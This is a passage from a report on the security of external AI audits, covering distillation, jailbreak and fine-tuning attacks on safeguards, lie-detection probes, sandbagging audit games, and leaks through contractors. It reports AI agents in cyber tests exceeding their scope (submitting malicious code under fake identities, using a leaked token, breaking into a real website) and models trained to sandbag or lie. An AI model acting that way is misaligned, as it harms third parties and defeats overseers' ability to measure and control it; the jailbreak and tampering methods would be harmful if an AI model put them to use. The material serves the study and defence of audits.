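Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning. They sent it to customers only in encrypted form, for the customer's software to return with the next request. Panfilov and colleagues found a flaw that let them recover the text from all three companies' models. They couldn't compare it with the originals, but on 120 programming problems the recovered text's length closely tracked the amount of reasoning the companies reported. They estimated that decoding 10,000 reasoning traces would cost about $720. After they told the companies, the attack stopped working.

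The same flaw exposed people who had published their own session logs. The team decoded 315,320 encrypted blocks from 6,708 public sessions, and 4.9% of the sessions contained at least one sensitive item. They recovered 62 keys to online services and 33 passwords from real users' logs, and some of the private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Auditors keep logs too, and they can't remove secrets from text they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues advise deleting the encrypted blocks before sharing any session that involved private information.

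#### The accusations against Chinese companies

The evidence of distillation at scale comes mostly from the companies that object to it. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, recalls that when DeepSeek released R1, a strong and apparently cheap model, in early 2025, OpenAI was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter and notes that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's work without permission. Liu reported that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations.

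Later that month, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek's share was small, according to the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. By September, the numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) were much larger.

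| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

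The rows cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. It says both companies recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by replaying the encrypted text in new sessions, a method close to the one Panfilov and colleagues used in their experiments.

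US security agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of distillation and calls it the core of their strategy. It names DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as products of distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025. But its list of the American models that DeepSeek copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The dates don't fit as written, though the agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3.

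There is a similar gap in the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that US officials had accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation and that researchers said the evidence was lacking. The agencies later stated that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Some outside evidence is consistent with that claim. In an experiment that Panfilov and colleagues present as exploratory, they started K3's reasoning with a short fragment of Claude's. K3's style shifted towards Claude's, and in some cases its answer was almost identical. However, a model could also pick up Claude's style from text on the public internet.

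Counts of exchanges show that someone collected the data, but not how much it improved the resulting models. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no figures.

#### How far distillation gets a competitor

Opinions differ widely on how much distillation helps. According to a 2024 blog post on the logit attack, most people, including the team behind the attack, had thought that distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. Few would say so now. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, quoted by Hindustan Times, estimates that the gap between Chinese and American AI, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a blog post from June 2026, grants that data from leading models gives a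 student model's reasoning a good start, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Neither Khan's estimate nor the blog post's argument settles how much data from American models contributed.

There is more agreement that distillation has limits. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, concludes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other firms' models, because the method could help it catch up but hardly overtake anyone. Someone who stole a model's weights would start with all of its capabilities.

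Developers can also make distillation harder. Anthropic gradually told customers less about Claude's reasoning, blocked suspicious accounts and began charging for some requests that it refuses. It says these measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90–99%, though the effect may not last.

#### What an auditor would add

Auditors who want to distil a model have no advantage over customers in the number of questions they can ask. The experiment with GPT-5.4 mini used 10,000 questions, or 500 a day over an audit of 20 business days, which an automated test could easily send. DeepSeek's alleged traffic in July was more than 800,000 exchanges a day, and any developer would notice that much traffic from an auditor.

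The auditor's advantage is the quality of the data. AL1 includes the model's written reasoning, which the companies in the table allegedly went to great trouble to get, and AL2 adds log-probabilities. An auditor may also have a version without harmlessness training, whose answers would teach a student model what the public model refuses to explain. Anthropic reports that distillation can transfer dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges barely touch on those subjects, so removing the obviously dangerous answers from an auditor's logs may not make the logs safe to leave unsecured.

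An auditor's logs are most useful to a rival when the model is unreleased. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models by September 2026, which it attributes to the general public not having access to them. An outside evaluator's saved test transcripts may be the only large set of such a model's answers outside the company.

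## Experiments on what internal access adds for attackers and for auditors

Auditors and attackers do much of the same work. To test a model's safeguards, an auditor tries to break them with the methods a criminal would use, then reports the results instead of exploiting them. Researchers who measure how much more testers achieve with greater access to a model therefore learn both how much harm a leak could do and how much an audit gains from that access.

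### Breaking safeguards without internals

An attacker who obtains an auditor's access gains only what it adds to an ordinary account, which already allows a lot. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But when AISI's experts attacked two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much work to break as the other for some kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), described an improvement of about that size, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

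FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, measured how much it costs to find jailbreaks. It ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four leading models, asking for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in every area cost $58, and finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. These costs assume an attacker who makes little effort, and experts would probably do better.

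If anyone can jailbreak a model for $58, an auditor's access to its internals is of almost no use to a jailbreaker. That access is much more useful against the two models that withstood the attacks, so the developers with the best safeguards face the greatest risk from leaked internals.

### What gradients add

Gradients show an attacker which changes to an input are likely to help. According to Casper and colleagues, gradient attacks dominate research on image models because a pixel can change by a tiny amount in whatever direction the gradient points. A word can't change by a tiny amount, so with text the gradient only indicates which swaps are worth trying, and the attacker still has to test them.

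Gradient attacks seem to lose most of their advantage when attackers adapt their methods to each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On one defence they reached 96% with gradients and 98% with a method that learned from feedback on its own attempts, without gradients. They call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend working on the text directly. In a contest they held with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario. Because the researchers chose whichever attack looked most promising for each defence, their results can't be used to compare levels of access, but they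 do show that attackers can often succeed without access to a model's internals.

Casper and colleagues would still want auditors to have gradients. They argue that gradient searches turn up unintelligible strings of text that no person would think of trying, so an audit without gradients misses a class of failures. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates, which don't show whether other methods find the same failures.

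Attackers can also build an attack on an open model, whose gradients anyone can compute, and try it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues recount that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), this works less well now because the latest models have better defences against such attack strings. That makes the closed model's own gradients more valuable, since an attack built with them doesn't have to transfer from another model. Auditors at AL3, the deepest of the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, get those gradients. A cap on outgoing data can stop someone from reconstructing the weights, but a working jailbreak is short enough to fit in a text message. However, a developer that learns of the jailbreak can block it, whereas it can't take back a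 stolen model.

If an audit only tests whether a model's safeguards hold, the developer could reasonably offer query access first and withhold gradient access until it is needed. If text-based attacks succeed, the auditor already knows the safeguards can be broken.

### What weights and fine-tuning add

Someone who can change a model's weights doesn't need to find a jailbreak. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent under $200 on further training of a Meta model that had gone through extensive safety training. The model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities.

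Defences against tampering still lag behind attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, some of which their makers had hardened against it. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (full, specific and convincing help). They counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that loses its general abilities is of little use to an attacker. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. The unhardened models with 7 to 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size doesn't seem to protect a model. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by less.

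One hardening method did reduce the worst score by 0.12, but it cut the model's result on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18%. Other methods looked better when Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack by allowing at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Under those limits, tuning one method's settings better cut a model's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer can impose limits like these when it runs the fine-tuning for an auditor, but not on a thief. An auditor who accepted them would learn little about the worst case.

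Overwriting a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 to 8 billion weights. This is a reason to let auditors overwrite activations before letting them fine-tune, if the audit question allows it.

These findings concern safeguards that teach a model to refuse. A model that never learned a dangerous subject has no suppressed knowledge for an attacker to recover, but Hossain and colleagues didn't test that approach. An attacker with stolen weights can also run the model without the developer's filters, and Davies found open models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

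Fine-tuning access can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, even without a copy of the weights. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 examples.

### Tampering as an audit method

Che and colleagues think auditors should tamper with models too, attacking them in stronger ways than users could. The worst behavior that testers find by searching for bad inputs is only a lower bound, because the model may be capable of worse. Engineers similarly test a structure by loading it well beyond what it will have to carry.

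Researchers experimented on models that had "unlearned" hazardous biology, meaning that extra training had suppressed the knowledge. The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test correctly. Eight unlearning methods lowered the score to between 24% and 32%, about what guessing would give. The researchers then attacked the unlearned models with five methods that changed only the input and six that changed the model itself.

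The best input attack on each model recovered little, with scores between 27% and 39%. An auditor with query access would have concluded that the knowledge was mostly gone. Tampering brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth stayed at 36%, but unlearning had badly damaged its ability to write fluently. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points.

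Fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of 65 versions of these models. The researchers then tested an attack that AISI had kept private from most of the team, as a stand-in for methods not yet invented, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of 65. So if fine-tuning can't bring out a dangerous ability, an input attack is unlikely to. The evidence is narrow, since every model derived from the same Llama model with 8 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

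An auditor needs write access for this test but doesn't need a copy of the weights. The auditor can supply the training examples and questions, and the developer can run the training on its own servers and return only the scores. The altered model is dangerous because it has regained whatever its developer suppressed, but the developer can delete it the same day.

### What outputs can prove

Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each level of access allows. De facto white-box access, where auditors run what they like on the developer's servers, supports every technique that works on the model itself, except copying its weights. Their case for deep access therefore doesn't require handing over the model. It rests partly on the claim that outputs can reveal a fault but never rule one out. For example, an auditor could test whether a model panders to its users' politics by asking it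 questions as a conservative and then as a liberal. This might reveal pandering, but finding none proves little. If no classifier can tell from the model's activations which kind of user it is talking to, the model has nothing to base its pandering on. That is stronger evidence that it doesn't pander, though it depends on how hard the auditor tried to build the classifier.

Cen and Alur are more optimistic about what auditors can learn from outputs. They point out that the same training data can produce models that behave quite differently, depending on settings and the random starting weights. An auditor therefore can't tell from the data or code how the product will behave, but can find out by querying it. To decide what more an auditor needs, they treat the audit as a statistical test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women equally, and calculates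 how likely the observed results would be if that were true. The threshold for rejecting the presumption determines how often the auditor wrongly accuses a developer. If outputs are enough to decide the test at that threshold, the auditor has no reason to ask for more access.

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) trained small networks on simulated patients to predict death after a brain haemorrhage, and planted a hidden relationship in some of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then looked for it with a tool for running calculations. It found the relationship in all 39 runs, and did as well in the 18 black-box runs, where it could only get predictions from the network, as when it had the weights. It also found a group of patients whose risk one network understated, in all three runs with the weights and all three without. A hospital could apparently check a small model like this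 without getting the weights from its vendor.

These networks had at most 20 inputs and 38,401 weights, so an auditor can explore nearly everything they do. An auditor can't do the same with language models. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more possible prompts 20 word fragments long than particles in the known universe.

Black-box results can misrepresent how an AI system behaves in practice, because a developer could send the auditor answers that the real model never gave, and a model might recognise the test and behave better than usual. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who might hide their prejudices from an auditor.

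### How much access three audits needed

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit. They varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing probe, and ran each combination 64 times.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer send the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
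| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Least access | The prediction | The prediction | The text of the reply |
| Most access | All three hidden layers | All three hidden layers | Activations at six depths |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | At least 100 and at most 3,000 transcripts for each model |
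| Gain from more access | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Score rises by 0.13 with the first layer shown, then by 0.01 or less per layer |
| Gain from more queries | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Little after about 100 | Score rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them |

The score in the last two columns is the chance that the probe rates a random bad case (such as a lie) as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Access always started at the network's last layer and extended back toward earlier ones.

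#### Fairness

Internals barely helped with fairness, for a reason that some arithmetic makes clear. The gap between two groups is

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |,

and both averages are averages of outputs. Suppose a hiring tool accepts about half of the applicants in each group, and the auditor splits *n* queries evenly between the groups. The typical error in the estimated gap is then √(0.25/(*n*/2) + 0.25/(*n*/2)) = 1/√*n*. With 100 queries that is 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 queries it is one point. A developer that wants to keep its architecture secret in a fairness audit can simply allow more queries.

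#### Manipulation

To simulate a dishonest developer, Goyal and colleagues replaced the model's answer to one input with its answer to a similar input that produced the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. An auditor who saw only yes or no couldn't do better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Any single "yes" is plausible, and the auditor would need to know the model already to recognize it as the wrong answer. Seeing the raw score raised detection by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains the most information about the input.

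A detector that averages 0.69 is still poor, even though access mattered most. The experiments also used tiny networks with five inputs. A developer that fakes answers could fake activations too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many consistent layers is harder than flipping one answer, which seems right, but they didn't test a developer who tried. If an auditor suspects the developer, it may be better to verify that the right program ran, for instance in a sealed enclave, than to collect activations from more layers.

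#### Lies

The lie-detecting probes worked on four real language models. The researchers used existing transcripts in which a system prompt had told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie only if the model otherwise knew the right answer. Probes given only the text and word probabilities scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts. Probes given one layer of activations scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Looking deeper into the network improved the scores very little.

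The benefit of full access varied by model. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. Mistral was also the only model whose deeper layers kept providing useful information. A rule that set the same level of access for every model would give some auditors too much and others too little.

The bigger problem is that the probes generalized poorly to new kinds of lies. With full access and as many transcripts as possible, they scored 0.99 on lies like those in their training and 0.67 on other kinds. In one of the new kinds, the model changed its usual answer under pressure, and two of the probes did no better than guessing. Using more transcripts generally made the problem worse, as did using more layers in some cases. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to spot traces of the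 instruction to lie.

The trade-off charts also use the best of each set of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they are. The study tested only access to activations, so it doesn't show whether weights or training data would have helped.

### Two auditing games

In a game that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, teams tried to work out what hidden objective a language model had picked up in training. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, and the team limited to ordinary queries through the API did not. This is some of the most direct evidence that deep access can change the conclusion of an audit, but it doesn't show whether the winning team needed the weights, the data or both. The distinction matters a lot to a developer, because sharing the weights exposes the whole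 product, unlike sharing a slice of the data.

Later that year, researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a harder game with models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, two that sandbagged and three that didn't. To mislead the auditors, it gave some of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to identify the ones that sandbagged.

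In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary prompts and train probes on the activations, but couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. The probes did better than any method based on outputs and correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but the double negatives also triggered them. In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

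Every kind of access failed as a way to detect sandbagging, but training could undo it. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer, taken from the test in question, brought every sandbagging model back to its full performance. Training on other tests didn't work. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, but the auditor does learn what the model can do. The other team had trained the sandbagging models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model developed by itself.

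### Trimming the deception audit

The auditor who wants to test an unreleased model for deception asked for the system prompt, a sample of the training data and read-only activations. These experiments suggest that the auditor could request less in one area and more in another.

For lies, the auditor should start with the text of the model's replies and ask for activations only if a probe on that text does badly, as it would on Mistral. It should then ask for one layer near the output. Goyal and colleagues averaged that layer's activations over each reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. For 3,000 transcripts, that is 768,000 numbers, less than a twentieth of the 17 million weights in one 4,096-by-4,096 layer. The 256-number summaries also come from a single point in the network, so the developer could hand them over with little worry.

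If the probe still does badly, access to more layers is unlikely to fix it. Examples of different kinds of lies, such as the model falsely denying knowledge or making false claims about itself, would help the auditor more. Collecting them takes queries and time but doesn't require the developer to reveal any secrets.

The system prompt is worth keeping in the request, to rule out that the model was only following instructions. The case for the data sample is weaker. The 2025 game hints that training data helps auditors uncover a hidden objective, but it doesn't show that a sample would be enough, or that data helps without the weights. The sample is also the riskiest item for a developer worried about rivals, so the auditor could reasonably wait to request it until the other tests find something that needs explaining.

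Read-only access to activations is not enough to detect deliberate underperformance. Taylor's auditors had it in the first phase and did very badly. Being able to train the model did help, but the auditor in this example didn't ask for that. Training counts as write access, which RUSI's experts rate as the riskiest kind, but the developer could do it on the auditor's behalf. The auditor could send one worked example and some test questions, and the developer could train a copy of the model, report its new score and delete the copy. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training themselves for now. An auditor who chooses the example and the questions can still check the result without logging in.

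## Leaks that passed through trusted outsiders

Since 2023, outsiders trusted by AI developers have leaked models, training guidance and logins several times. Developers therefore have reason to value audits in which the auditor never logs in or receives only scores, since this leaves no account to steal or no files to lose. Most of these outsiders were researchers, customers or contractors rather than safety auditors, so the cases are an imperfect guide to the risks of an audit.

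### Two models that left as files

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for it. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta granted access case by case to academics and people in government and civil society, under a licence limited to noncommercial research. Approved researchers could download the weights and run them on their own computers. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that about a week after the release, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the whole package.

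The licence restricted what researchers could do with the files, but Meta apparently had no technical way to stop them passing the files on. In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered giving access through an interface or in a restricted environment on Meta's systems. Either would have let researchers run many of their tests without a copy. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

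Meta may have known who leaked the model. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker forgot to remove a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks, and that Meta had taken no visible action some days later. Identifying the leaker would not have recovered the weights. Meta also sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, but the leaker had used BitTorrent, which spreads a file across the computers of everyone who downloads it, so no single website could remove it.

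The senators' examples of misuse by then were mild, such as people using LLaMA to write Tinder messages. They worried more about the requests it would fulfill, such as writing a note from a supposed son in trouble asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta doesn't seem to have lost much. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, and Meta later published the weights of LLaMA's successor.

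Mistral, an AI company in Paris, had a model leaked in a similar way a year later. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, it had retrained Meta's Llama 2 and given them early copies. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, later wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which suggests that the terms were loose. Around 28 January 2024, someone with the username Miqu Dev posted the model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Mensch wrote on X, in a post that VentureBeat quoted, that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of the early customers had leaked it. As with LLaMA, the outsider held a working copy, so one person could release it.

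The leaked copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight with fewer digits so the model could run on cheaper computers. This didn't protect Mistral, because another user soon made an unquantised version, which can't restore the lost digits but is easier to train further. The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies where a file came from. Mensch didn't explain how Mistral traced the leak, but if each customer's copy had its own mark, the watermark would have identified the customer whose copy leaked.

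Mistral did almost nothing in response. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution" and didn't ask for the model's removal. In early user tests, the model matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most tasks, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. But Mensch called it an old model and said the company had made good progress since. Mistral could joke about the leak because it had a better model coming. A developer that gives weights to an auditor before a release would be handing over its newest model, and the same leak would do it far more harm.

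### A spreadsheet in an open folder

Surge AI is a contractor whose gig workers wrote prompts and answers that Anthropic used to fine-tune its Claude models. In 2025 a spreadsheet of instructions for those workers was found in a Google Drive folder that anyone could open. It listed more than 120 websites they could use, including Harvard's and the Mayo Clinic's, and more than 50 they had to avoid, including The New York Times and Reddit. Surge took the spreadsheet down after the news site Business Insider pointed it out, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

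Nobody had to break in, because one folder's sharing setting left its contents exposed. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had no knowledge of the list, which Surge had reportedly drawn up on its own. Anthropic was therefore in no position to check the setting, whatever its contract with Surge required.

Auditors routinely write notes on the samples of training data they study, and these notes may reveal more about the developer's methods than the samples do. Limits on the files that the developer sends out don't cover the notes.

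A rival would have learned little from Surge's list, since companies already know that the Mayo Clinic is a good source on medicine. The list of sites to avoid was more awkward for Anthropic. Tom's Guide thought copyright or licensing worries were the most likely reason for it, and Reddit was suing Anthropic at the time over alleged misuse of its data. A leaked training document may be most useful to opposing lawyers in a lawsuit like this.

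### From Mercor to Claude Mythos Preview

Mercor, a data company in San Francisco, held much more. It hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to produce training data, and its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was therefore part of several competitors' data pipelines at once.

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. On 27 March 2026 a hacker group called TeamPCP used a stolen login to publish two malicious versions of the library, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). These versions were available for about 40 minutes and could collect passwords and access keys from any computer that installed and ran them. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed responsibility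 for the breach and offered the stolen data for sale.

Court filings and the hackers' own claims put the stolen data at about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Mercor had not confirmed the full scope, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. The AI companies were most worried about their selection criteria, labelling rules and training strategies, which may also have been taken.

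A contractor who sued Mercor alleges that the company relied on the library without enough monitoring. If the hackers took four terabytes, as they claim, no limit on outgoing data stopped them. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so four terabytes is the size of more than 25 copies.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, but OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether Mercor had exposed its training data. By July, though, Mercor was in talks for a valuation of $20 billion, double its previous one (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). One company in an investment boom doesn't prove much, but a developer shouldn't assume that the fear of losing clients will make a supplier careful.

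In April, information from the Mercor breach helped a small group of people reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most closely held models. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Apple, because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group, members of a private channel on the chat service Discord, got in on the day of the announcement. According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access through that job. The group also guessed where the model was located online, using what the Mercor breach had revealed about Anthropic's past practices. Those practices included the names Anthropic had given to earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized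 users access to Claude Mythos*.

A guess like that should fail, because a system that checks each account's permission for each model will block someone who knows the address but lacks permission. The contractor's login apparently gave access to more than the job required. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions that the group reportedly also had access to several other unreleased Anthropic models, which points to the same fault.

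Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and there was no sign that the group had got beyond the contractor's systems. The members reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and they still had access when Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote about the case on 23 April. They could get the model's answers but not its weights, so Anthropic could cut them off, which Meta and Mistral couldn't do to anyone who had downloaded their files. But anyone who had saved the answers would still have them. The access restriction that Anthropic credits with protecting its Mythos models from distillation evidently doesn't keep everyone out.

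David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at those 40 companies probably had access. If each person with access had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% for 1,000 people and 1% for a team of 10. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but the difference between large and small groups matters more than the exact figure, and audit teams are small. Lindner also thinks China already has the model, though his only argument is that if a random Discord group could get in, a state could.

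Mercor's problem came from serving several competitors at once, and using a small team doesn't remove it. An audit firm with deep access to three developers would be a similar target, and one break-in could expose all three.

### Two test environments that let the models out

In a statement of 4 August titled *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI described two incidents in which its models reached real systems on the internet during tests by AISI and by Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. The testers' systems failed to contain the models, but the statement describes no loss of weights, code or training data.

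AISI had GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters switched off, so that the test would measure what the model could do. From 25 July, AI agents running on models from two companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into three simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text, an exercise called capture the flag. AISI let the agents use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't cover what they could do on the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to what happened.

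AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Seventeen involved a model that *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Mythos 5. It used fake identities to submit malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The other two events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, it used a GitHub login token that an agent running on the other model had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it made a server on its test machine reachable from the internet, with attack code on it, though the setup didn't work.

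AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days into the test. It contained the activity quickly, within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. That is a long time for a developer not to know what its model, with its filters off, has done on other people's systems.

Irregular meant to run its tests offline and told the models they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In one test, the target's invented name happened to match a real website's address. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, then found login details and used them to operate the site. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and notified the affected parties.

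Irregular had also been testing Anthropic's models. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had got into another organisation's real systems, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. All six took place in Irregular's test environment. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

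Security failures also happen in tests that developers run themselves. Earlier in July, OpenAI's models escaped from one of the company's own tests and broke into Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

The GitHub token case shows that an AI agent can expose a login that its human supervisors thought was safe. This matters for secrecy because an auditor's machines hold logins to the developer's systems. The harm also didn't require reading or changing a model's internals. It took only AL1, the lowest access level, which includes querying a model with its filters off. OpenAI said it would review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards in outside tests, and what it expects for isolation, login handling, monitoring and incident reporting. Irregular is writing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

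### Theft by employees and hackers

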